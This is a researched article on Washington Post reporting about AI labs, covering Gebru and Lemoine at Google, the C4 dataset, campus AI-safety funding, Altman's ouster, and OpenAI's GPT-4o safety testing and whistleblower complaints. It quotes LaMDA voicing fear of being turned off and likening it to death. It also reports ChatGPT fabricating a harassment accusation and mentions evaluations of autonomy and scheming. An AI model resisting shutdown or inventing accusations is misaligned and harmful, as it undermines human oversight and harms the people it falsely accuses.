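# The Washington Post's reporting on AI labs, safety and whistleblowers

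## Google's AI ethicists and the engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient, 2020 to 2022

The Washington Post is a daily newspaper based in Washington, D.C. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who has his own business interests in AI, bought it in 2013. Like most large American papers, it has separate editors for news and opinion, so its opinion columns don't indicate what its reporters have found.

Much of the Post's reporting on AI concerns large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A program that does this well can write and hold a conversation. Companies test these models in private and often don't publish the results, and confidentiality agreements commonly bind their staff. The public therefore tends to learn about the tests from employees, many of whom will talk only if the reporter withholds their names. Readers cannot question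 an unnamed source, so it helps when a story has documents or an insider willing to speak on the record. The Post had much more of this evidence for some stories than for others.

Nitasha Tiku wrote several of the main articles. She joined the Post in 2019 to cover the people who shape Silicon Valley's culture and those affected by their power. She later lost her job there in layoffs, according to *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026), which also describes her beat.

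### Gebru's exit and the paper behind it

In December 2020 Tiku reported on a dispute inside Google. Timnit Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and was known for research showing that facial recognition software failed far more often on dark-skinned women than on white men. She had written a paper on the risks of large language models with colleagues inside and outside Google. Her superiors told her and her Google co-authors to retract it or remove their names.

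Tiku's *Google hired Timnit Gebru to be an outspoken critic of unethical AI* draws on internal documents and on interviews with Gebru and unnamed employees. According to the documents, Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, made only one suggestion in his review of Gebru's work, that her team help keep a promising new language tool in line with Google's AI principles. Gebru replied that a paper on the ethical risks of such models was already under way, and on 20 October Dean asked to see a draft. Six weeks later, Gebru was no longer at Google.

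Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Dean's memo to staff in full. Dean wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He also wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted in the review. In her own email, included in the same article, Gebru wrote that she was ordered to retract the paper at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, and that her manager could read her criticism of it from a confidential document but could not give her the document.

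The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to Dean, Gebru said that if Google refused her conditions, she would leave and work on an end date. Google then ended her employment immediately, while she was on vacation. "Fired" seems a fair word for that, although she had raised the possibility of leaving herself. Another claim in Tiku's story has weaker support. Unnamed employees said that papers praising language models got an easier review than papers criticising them, but the story includes no count of cases to support this.

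*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al.), published in March 2021, argued among other things that fluent text misleads people. When people read or listen, they form a rough picture of what the writer or speaker believes, intends and takes for granted, even if they have never met that person. According to the paper, a language model has no intention to communicate anything, because it stitches together forms of words according to how often they combine in its training data (hence "parrot", with "stochastic" meaning governed by chance). Readers still imagine a speaker behind the text and supply its meaning themselves.

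Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper's first author, University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, gives Mitchell's real name in the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2022). Google fired Mitchell too, in February 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that she had used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru.

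### Lemoine's claim

Blake Lemoine was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In the autumn of 2021 he signed up to test LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), Google's unreleased system for building chatbots, for discriminatory or hateful speech. Part of the job was to ask about religion and check the answers for bias against particular faiths, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). In those conversations Lemoine noticed the chatbot producing text about its own rights and personhood, and he pressed further. He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had experiences, such as fear, and did not merely produce words about them.

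*The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), published on 11 June, describes what Lemoine did about his belief that LaMDA was sentient. In April he shared a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" with top executives. In its most quoted passage, Lemoine asked LaMDA what it was afraid of, and the reply described "a very deep fear of being turned off". When he asked whether that would be something like death, LaMDA replied, "It would be exactly like death for me."

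Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient and dismissed it. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and he spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he regarded as unethical conduct by Google. On 6 June the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed a 200-person mailing list under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", but nobody replied.

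Later accounts disagree about when Lemoine's leave began. Lodewick (2022) writes in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* that the leave followed the publication of the transcripts, but Bloomberg's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022) places it before publication, as Tiku does. Lemoine later told Wired that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and had chosen to retain him after a conversation at Lemoine's house. He also said that Google answered the lawyer's filings with a cease-and-desist letter, which Google denied.

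### What Tiku's own test showed

In early June, Lemoine invited Tiku over and let her try the system herself, a chance few reporters on this subject had. She asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It replied, "No, I don't think of myself as a person", and described itself as an AI-powered dialog agent. Lemoine said she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot she seemed to want. When she tried again, following his advice on phrasing, the conversation became fluent.

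A language model produces a continuation that suits the text so far, so a question that takes personhood for granted tends to get a person's answer. Near the start of Lemoine's transcript, he tells LaMDA he is "generally assuming" it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if that is true. LaMDA's reply is yes. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), cites a trial by Reed Berkowitz, who put nearly the same question to OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, but with "not sentient" in place of "sentient". GPT-3's output agreed with that too. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was impressed enough by Lemoine's transcript to "stop and think for a second", but he observed in the comments below his post *Alright, so here are my comments…* that a different prompt will get LaMDA to report a completely different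 inner experience.

An answer is evidence of sentience only to the extent that a sentient system would be more likely to give it than a system without experiences. If the wording of the question determines the answer, "yes, I am a person" is almost no evidence either way, and neither is the "no" that Tiku received. Lemoine's excuse for that "no", that the system was saying what suited Tiku, sounds like special pleading, but the same tendency undermines his own evidence. A system that did have experiences might also say whatever suited the person typing. The test therefore discredits questioning the system as a way to find out whether it is sentient, but doesn't settle whether it is.

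Tiku's test was also rough. She reports two sessions, and the only exchange she describes from the fluent one is about climate change, for which LaMDA suggested public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and using reusable bags. She does not say in her story whether she asked about personhood again under Lemoine's rules, which would have been the most useful comparison.

### The transcript

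The conversation that readers shared that weekend combined nine sessions, four on 28 March 2022 and five on 30 March, according to the methodology note in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). Lemoine and an unnamed collaborator cut it for length, moved some exchanges out of order and rewrote some of their own prompts, marking those "[edited]". They did not change LaMDA's wording, but they sometimes joined its replies into one where they had typed "continue" or "go on". Lemoine's introduction to the public version mentions the separate sessions and the edited prompts, but not the reordering or the joined replies.

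None of this amounts to forgery, and the memo linked the raw logs so that colleagues could check. But the transcript that outsiders read was selected by two people who already had a view. Futurism pointed out that generating a lot of text and keeping the best of it is an old way to make a program look smarter than it is.

Even the selected exchanges weaken Lemoine's case, because LaMDA's false claims about what it has done make its claims about its feelings poor evidence. It says it enjoys time with "friends and family". When Lemoine remarks that it often claims to have done things he knows it never did, such as being in a classroom, it replies that it was trying to empathise. It also says it gets lonely after days without talking to anyone, then says a moment later that it lacks the separation that makes humans lonely.

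The memo is more careful than its reputation suggests. It says its authors cannot definitively answer whether LaMDA was sentient. It also points out a problem that most of the coverage skipped: LaMDA generated personas whose properties varied between conversations, so it was unclear whether the supposedly sentient thing was the system or the character it was producing. The journalist Max Read was sceptical. Google's own paper on LaMDA describes it playing Mount Everest, and Read thought Lemoine had been talking to LaMDA playing "a sentient artificial intelligence", a role that decades of science fiction had already defined.

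### Who held what

Lemoine, an ordained Christian mystic, told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and only afterwards ran experiments to prove it. "I know a person when I talk to it," he said. He later made a much weaker claim to TechTarget, saying that he hadn't meant "sentient" in any particular scientific sense, since science has no definition of the word, and that he wanted Google to study the system with the tools of psychology.

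Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "(and lots of evidence against it)". His statement did not list that evidence. He also said that such systems imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences. He told Business Insider, for *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*, that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that Google knew of no one else who had made such claims.

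Bender told Tiku that "we now have machines that can mindlessly generate words," but that people had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Mitchell had liked Lemoine at Google and used to introduce him to newcomers as the company's conscience. When she read a shortened version of his memo, she saw a computer program and an example of what the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had warned about.

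Two days before Tiku's story appeared, Agüera y Arcas argued in the Economist that neural networks were striding toward consciousness. He wrote of his own chats with LaMDA, "I felt the ground shift under my feet." He could consistently hold this view and still overrule the engineer who believed LaMDA was already sentient, but their positions could seem rather close.

Google fired Lemoine on 22 July 2022. *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (Kantrowitz, 2022) reports that he broke the news himself hours later while recording a podcast. Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently violated employment and data security policies, according to a Reuters report in Israel Hayom, *Google fires engineer who claimed company's AI chatbot 'sentient'* (2022). The company told Engadget that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews (*Google fires researcher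 who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

### Did the claim deserve the attention?

Many experts rejected the claim that the chatbot was sentient. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts", and Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found almost nobody who disagreed, even in a field prone to disputes. Kahn also doubted that the story would have received so much attention if Google had not already forced out Gebru and Mitchell. In a Post opinion piece, *We warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient. Now it's happening* (2022), Gebru and Mitchell urged the press to hold companies to account and stop being dazzled by systems that only seem magical.

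Google had assigned Lemoine to check LaMDA for hateful and discriminatory output, but Tiku's long story barely covers what he found. After he was fired, *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) relayed his allegation that LaMDA had answered a question about religious groups by saying Muslims were more violent than Christians. Such a finding would have been easier to check than a claim of sentience, and it bore on products Google meant to sell.

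The charge is weaker as a criticism of Tiku's article in particular. Her headline attributes the belief to the engineer, and the article includes the views of Bender, Mitchell and Google, as well as her own failed first attempt. Her subject was a man who came to believe a chatbot was sentient, and her account of that has held up well. Read suspected at the time that people like Lemoine, more than LaMDA, might be the future of AI. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the episode "a wake-up call" about how readily people confuse creativity, intelligence and consciousness. *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), from the research institute DAIR, lists the engineer's claim among the harms predicted in the parrots paper. Lemoine knew how the system worked and had been testing it for months. If he could be persuaded, members of the public who knew less about it were likely to be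 persuaded too, and many have been.

AI companies now disagree about whether their models could be sentient. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and in October 2026 it announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty toward them. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) describes both positions.

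Chalmers's paper addresses the dispute without relying on what a chatbot says about itself. He asked what Gabriel's "lots of evidence against it" might be. His candidates included the lack of senses and a body, a unified set of goals, and the feedback loops that some theories of consciousness require. He put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10 percent, but noted that engineers were already trying to add most of the missing features. He thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that systems with all of them would exist within a decade, and at least a 50 percent chance that such systems would be conscious. Together, these estimates imply at least a 25 percent chance of conscious systems within a decade.

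## Training data, the argument over AI doom and OpenAI's board crisis, 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, less than six months after Tiku's story about Lemoine. Readers could now see what a language model could do by trying one themselves, without relying on someone else's transcript, and the Post began covering AI across the newsroom.

In February 2023 the Post covered the erratic and sometimes hostile replies of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. In April it reported that ChatGPT had falsely accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment, citing a Post article that did not exist. In August it described workers in the Philippines who labelled data for AI companies and complained of late or missing pay. In November it showed that image generators produced pictures full of racial and gender stereotypes from ordinary prompts.

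### The websites in the training data

A language model's output depends on the text it learned from, and by 2023 some companies had stopped describing that text. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed only that it had used publicly available data and data licensed from others, citing competition and safety as its reasons for withholding further details. Kevin Schaul, Szu Yu Chen and Tiku therefore examined a collection that outsiders could obtain, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and published their results on 19 April 2023.

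Google made C4 by cleaning up a snapshot of the web that the nonprofit Common Crawl took in April 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) had already described the process. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had just fired, co-wrote the paper. The filters removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. This left about 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 365 million pages.

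Google does not offer C4 for download, but researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had rebuilt it. They first gave the Post a list of the 1,000 largest sites. Chen and Schaul recall in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound* that these held only 8 percent of the tokens, too few to represent the whole. The reporters then obtained the full list of 15.7 million sites. They merged mobile and desktop versions of the same site, ranked the results by number of tokens, and sorted them using categories from the web analytics firm Similarweb, many of which they revised by hand. Similarweb could not categorize about a third of the sites, often because they had gone offline.

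Google's patent archive came first, with 0.46 percent of all tokens. Wikipedia had 0.19 percent, the document-sharing site Scribd 0.07 percent and the New York Times 0.06 percent, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*. News was the third-largest category, and half of the ten largest sites were news outlets. Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty, puts the category's share at 13 percent in a policy brief that draws on the Post's work. The Post's own site came twelfth in the 2021 ranking by Dodge and colleagues, or eleventh if Wikipedia's desktop and mobile sites count as one.

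Most of the attention went to the worst sites. The Russian state outlet RT and the far-right site Breitbart were both in the top 200, and the white supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th. Gizmodo wrote that C4 "mostly relied on some heinous sources", but listed patents and an encyclopedia as the two largest. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004 percent of the 156 billion tokens, or about 62,000, roughly the length of a short novel. The voter registration databases of Colorado and Florida, which were among the largest sites, seem a more serious problem because they hold personal details of people who never chose to publish them.

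Chen and Schaul found their personal websites in the data, which persuaded them to build a tool that let readers look up any site. In *Search the 15.7 million websites in Google's C4 dataset*, Goodwin used it to find several of his company's sites. A high rank can mislead, because even the largest sites are a tiny part of the total. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten training collections, found that the New York Times has the most pages of any site in C4, but less than 0.05 percent of the total.

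The Post had only indirect evidence about ChatGPT, although its headline advertised the "secret list of websites" behind "AI like ChatGPT". Google had used C4 to train its T5 model, and C4 made up 12.5 percent of the training data for LaMDA, the system that Lemoine tested. It also made up 15 percent of the data for Meta's LLaMA. OpenAI would not tell the Post anything about ChatGPT's data, according to *We're Washington Post reporters who analyzed Google's C4 data set*, the reporters' question-and-answer session with readers. The reporters knew that the data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, began with at least 41 Common Crawl snapshots. Tiku thought it "safe to say that something akin to C4" had been part of it.

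That inference is reasonable for GPT-3 but weaker for ChatGPT. OpenAI applied its own filters, added pages that Reddit users had recommended, and later adjusted ChatGPT using people's ratings of its answers. C4 therefore shows what kinds of text were available in 2019, but not how much of each kind OpenAI used. The publisher Ziff Davis later found evidence that the old public collections still influenced newer models, according to Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data to train* (2024), though as a publisher it has a commercial reason to want that result.

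OpenAI and Google both told the Post that they worked hard to remove problematic material. But filtering can also do damage. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of banned words disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about gay and transgender people.

One reader asked whether the offensive material showed up in what the models wrote, and Tiku replied that this was an open research question. Dodge and colleagues had begun to study it by giving a question-answering model 294,000 questions, each asking it to choose between members of two ethnic groups. The model tended to favour Jewish people and to disfavour Arab people. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". Two groups are too few to establish that this difference caused the model's bias, but this kind of test addresses the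 reader's question more directly than any ranking of websites.

The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for more than 2,200 news organisations, cited the Post's figures that October in *How the pervasive copying of expressive works to train and fuel generative* (2023), which argues that training on news without permission infringes copyright. Citing an analysis it had commissioned, the group also made the stronger claim that some popular training collections contained publishers' work at between 5 and almost 100 times its rate in Common Crawl's raw data. The Post also had a stake in the issue, since C4 contained its own articles.

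The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In July 2026 the Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked a federal court for sanctions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). Many publishers have also tried to keep their newer work out of training data, as the headline of Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* indicates.

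### Effective altruism on campus

Gebru appears again in an article Tiku published in July 2023, this time as a critic of people who feared that AI might end humanity. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do as much good as they can and to compare causes by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it. By this measure, even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction can outweigh a great deal of ordinary charity.

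Tiku argued that wealthy donors had brought the fear of rogue AI from the margins of the tech industry into the mainstream and were now recruiting for the cause at elite universities. Her article, republished by the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had put nearly half a billion dollars into training and recruiting people to work on the problem. Its new fellowship offered undergraduate organisers as much as $80,000 a year. They could also receive $14,500 towards health insurance, and their groups could claim expenses of up to $100,000. AI safety groups had formed on about 20 campuses in the previous year and a half.

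The foundation gave more than $1.5 million to Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change, to start a programme on existential risk at Stanford. A student there, Gabriel Mukobi, had announced his AI safety group in a blog post that described a "funnel" for promising recruits and a plan to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Edwards worried that the movement's writers checked one another's work on web forums and bypassed academic experts.

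Gebru told Tiku that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists thought that the movement drew attention away from harms that had already happened, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. That autumn, Shazeda Ahmed, a Princeton researcher whom Tiku also interviewed, addressed the same theme in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023). It contrasted the idea of safety behind the British government's AI summit with errors that had already deprived people of state benefits or asylum.

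Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, and that both it and the larger danger came from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. He said the foundation had backed work on the theoretical risks partly because others neglected them as speculative. It had funded pandemic work in the same way before the coronavirus.

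The main weakness in using the article to argue against the fear of AI, as Levine's comparison with pandemics suggests, is that a concern can be true whoever funds it. But if students receive salaries, travel and free books for taking up a cause, the growth in campus groups is weak evidence that its arguments are good. The same caution applies to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had investments to protect when he warned against hyping the danger. It applies much less to Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research, who gave up a job at Google to warn about the technology.

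Tiku gives less space to whether the fear is justified. When she asked Edwards if AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", saying too many humans would be in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. The article gives no basis for that estimate. Luby, who taught the same class, seemed to find the arguments for concern persuasive, and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. The article is more balanced than its subheading, which describes a "billionaire-backed movement" recruiting students "to fight killer AI". *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the subheading.

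Tiku mentions only in passing that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, was married to one of Anthropic's co-founders and that another was his brother-in-law. The campus groups helped their members find jobs at AI start-ups and safety nonprofits, so a foundation with close family ties to an AI company was paying to train people whom such companies might hire.

### Sam Altman's firing and return

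On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) noted that the announcement gave no details. Altman had his job back within a week, but the public still did not know what he was supposed to have done.

On 8 December, Tiku reported that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman that autumn. The leaders, some of whom managed large teams, alleged that he had been psychologically abusive, had pitted employees against each other and had caused chaos and delays. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* quotes the passage, which Tiku attributes to two people "familiar with the board's thinking". Her sources also said that several directors had had similar experiences with Altman and that some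 felt he had lied to them, according to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was 'Psychologically Abusive' Before Ouster*.

The report added specific complaints by staff to what had been a vague dispute about candour. But it relied on two unnamed people who knew the board's side, and the board had strong reason to justify a decision that had just been reversed. In May 2024 Helen Toner, who had voted as a director to remove Altman, gave a similar account under her own name. She said two executives had reported psychological abuse and a "toxic atmosphere", according to Windows Central's *An ex-OpenAI board member says reports of psychological abuse*. Quartz reported that she also said employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics.

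Toner's account makes it much more likely that Tiku described the complaints accurately. It is weaker evidence that the complaints were fair, because Toner too was on the board's side. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that an outside law firm had reviewed the firing and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

In November 2023, days after OpenAI fired Altman, the Post reported that he had not left his previous job, as president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, entirely by choice. Earlier accounts said he had stepped down in 2019, but the Post reported that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder and Altman's mentor, had asked him to leave. Al-Sibai put it more bluntly in *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, writing that Graham had fired him.

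Graham disputed this on X in May 2024. By his account, Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI. When Altman was about to become chief executive of OpenAI's new for-profit arm, Y Combinator told him that it should find someone else to run the incubator if he planned to work at OpenAI full time, and he agreed. Graham added that he would have been equally happy for Altman to leave OpenAI and stay at Y Combinator.

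In both versions, Y Combinator raised the matter and Altman left as a result. They differ over whether he could have stayed, and so over whether he was fired. Graham took part in the events and gave his account under his own name, though he was also defending a protégé. Toner repeated that Y Combinator had fired Altman, but she joined OpenAI's board two years after he left the incubator, so her remark adds little to the Post's report. On this evidence, "pressed to choose" is a safer description than "fired".

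### The Technology 202

The Post also had a daily newsletter, The Technology 202, for readers who followed technology policy closely. Cat Zakrzewski launched it on 4 December 2018, and its announced subjects already included AI (Roush, 2018, *Washington Post starts a tech newsletter*).

The Technology 202 newsletter came out five days a week and also ran as a separate page on the Post's website. Each issue combined Zakrzewski's own reporting with articles and posts from elsewhere. The editor of the paper's 202 newsletters said in Digiday's *The Washington Post's newsletter brand, 202, is outgrowing the inbox* that she wanted enough scoops to compete for space on the homepage. Zakrzewski wrote the newsletter with a researcher, Tonya Riley, and regularly surveyed an invited panel of more than 100 people from technology companies, government and consumer groups. MediaPost's *'WaPo' Technology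 202 Network Joins Tech, Consumer, Government Leaders* lists Google, Facebook and Amazon among the members' employers. The panel gave readers quick access to informed opinion, some of it from companies with a direct stake in the policies under discussion.

Zakrzewski moved to a reporting job on technology policy in June 2021, and Cristiano Lima, later Lima-Strong, came from Politico to take over the newsletter, which passed 100,000 subscribers under him. Talking Biz News quotes an interview about that milestone in which he named antitrust law, President Biden's new enforcers and the harms of social media as the three biggest fronts to watch. He did not mention AI. He described European laws as pending, which suggests that he was speaking in early 2022, before ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject in Congress. Will Oremus, one of the reporters on the Turley story, later joined him as co-writer.

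In May 2023 Altman testified at a Senate hearing on how to regulate AI. That same day Tiku answered readers' questions about C4 in a Washington Post session, and one reader asked if Congress was likely to act. She said the senators seemed to place a lot of trust in Altman, and warned that when an industry helps to write the laws, "the public gets transparency in name only". She added that states sometimes step in when Congress does not. Two months later the leading AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House.

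Zakrzewski moved from covering technology policy to the Post's White House team in January 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Zakrzewski joining Washington Post White House team*). Lima-Strong, who was still writing the policy newsletter, left the following month for the nonprofit publication Tech Policy Press (Roush, 2025, *Washington Post's Lima-Strong joining Tech Policy Press*).

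## OpenAI's rushed safety tests and the whistleblowers' complaint, 2024

In July 2023, AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House that covered independent safety testing and public transparency. More than a dozen companies eventually signed on. Breaking the promises carried no legal penalty, and the White House intended them to last only until similar regulation came into force. In 2024, several people who had worked at OpenAI began to talk about how it handled safety.

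### The departures and the exit agreements

William Saunders, a research engineer, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. He later said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, done to meet launch dates. On 13 May OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model to power ChatGPT. The next day it announced the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and then changed his mind. Jan Leike resigned within days and complained on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

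Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power for the work, but unnamed sources said it never delivered it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). OpenAI then moved the team's work to other parts of the company.

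Vox, not the Post, first reported in May that OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing equity they had already earned unless they agreed not to disparage, or criticise, the company. By 23 May, Fortune (2024) had listed leaks about OpenAI's "aggressive tactics against former employees" among Altman's public relations problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

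Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on 4 June. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes The New York Times's description of the OpenAI insiders as objecting to "a culture of recklessness and secrecy".

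The Post therefore came fairly late to the subject. In July it added an account of how OpenAI had tested one model and news of a formal complaint to a federal regulator.

### One week of tests

Preparedness testing is OpenAI's procedure for checking, before release, whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, which the company defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. Testers rate the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy (whether the model could copy or improve itself, or acquire resources, without human help). The model's overall rating is the worst of the four, and OpenAI may release the model only if that rating is medium or lower once safeguards are in place. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises the company's leaders.

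GPT-4o was the first major model to which OpenAI could apply the procedure. On 12 July 2024 Pranshu Verma and colleagues reported in the Post that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush through it to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Their article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relies on three anonymous sources who feared retaliation. Testers completed the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party in San Francisco to celebrate the model. One of the three sources said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

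Another unnamed person, a representative of the preparedness team, gave part of OpenAI's side. He confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that a week had been sufficient. In April, he had seen that time would be tight and agreed on a "fallback plan" with leaders including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

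His team held dry runs for a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The representative said he definitely didn't think the team had "skirted" on the tests, but conceded that this was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

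The one-week figure is solid, since a company representative confirmed it. The two sides disagreed about whether a week was enough, and the article offers little evidence to settle that. It gives no normal length for such tests, and the procedure was so new that there hardly was one. The fallback plan addresses much of the complaint about the party, because OpenAI would probably have had some version of GPT-4o to celebrate whatever the tests found. It is less reassuring about the tests themselves, because it depended on the testers finding any problem and the advisory group recognising it, and both were short of time.

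Nobody in the article alleges that OpenAI skipped a test or that GPT-4o failed one, and staff had expected it to pass. The headline, "OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test", could easily mislead, because the source said that the staff "failed at the process".

### OpenAI's published results

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks, appeared on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three of the four risk areas and barely medium in persuasion, so its overall rating was medium. OpenAI based the persuasion rating on a comparison of the model's articles and chats about politics with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of the twelve comparisons.

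In the other areas, the model was far from dangerous. Given ten attempts at each hacking exercise, it solved 19 percent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed the full task of setting up a working copy of an AI model by itself.

These results match what the staff had expected. They are weaker evidence that the process was sound, because hurried testers are more likely to miss an ability than to report one that doesn't exist, and because OpenAI produced the results itself. The company says it ran evaluations throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". That sweep may have taken place during the week the Post described, but OpenAI gives no dates for it.

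According to OpenAI, more than 100 external testers probed versions of the model from early March to late June, before and after the May launch. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model's autonomy and capacity for scheming only after OpenAI had released the text version to the public. Held's claim of "extensive internal and external" tests is true, but some of the external testing came too late to affect the launch.

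### The letter to the SEC

A day after the story about the tests, the Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The story drew on a seven-page letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, which referred to formal complaints submitted in June. The Post got the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, credits the Post with the story and says the letter represents "one or more" whistleblowers.

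The letter accused OpenAI of several unlawful terms in its employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements:

- Employees had to give up their right to whistleblower awards. Congress created these payments to encourage reports and to support people who may lose their careers by making them.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. Anyone who asked for it would reveal to OpenAI that they were about to report something.
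- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

According to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) by KKC, the whistleblowers' law firm, employees also had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even where the agreements broke securities law. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper agreement and make it inform past and present staff of their rights.

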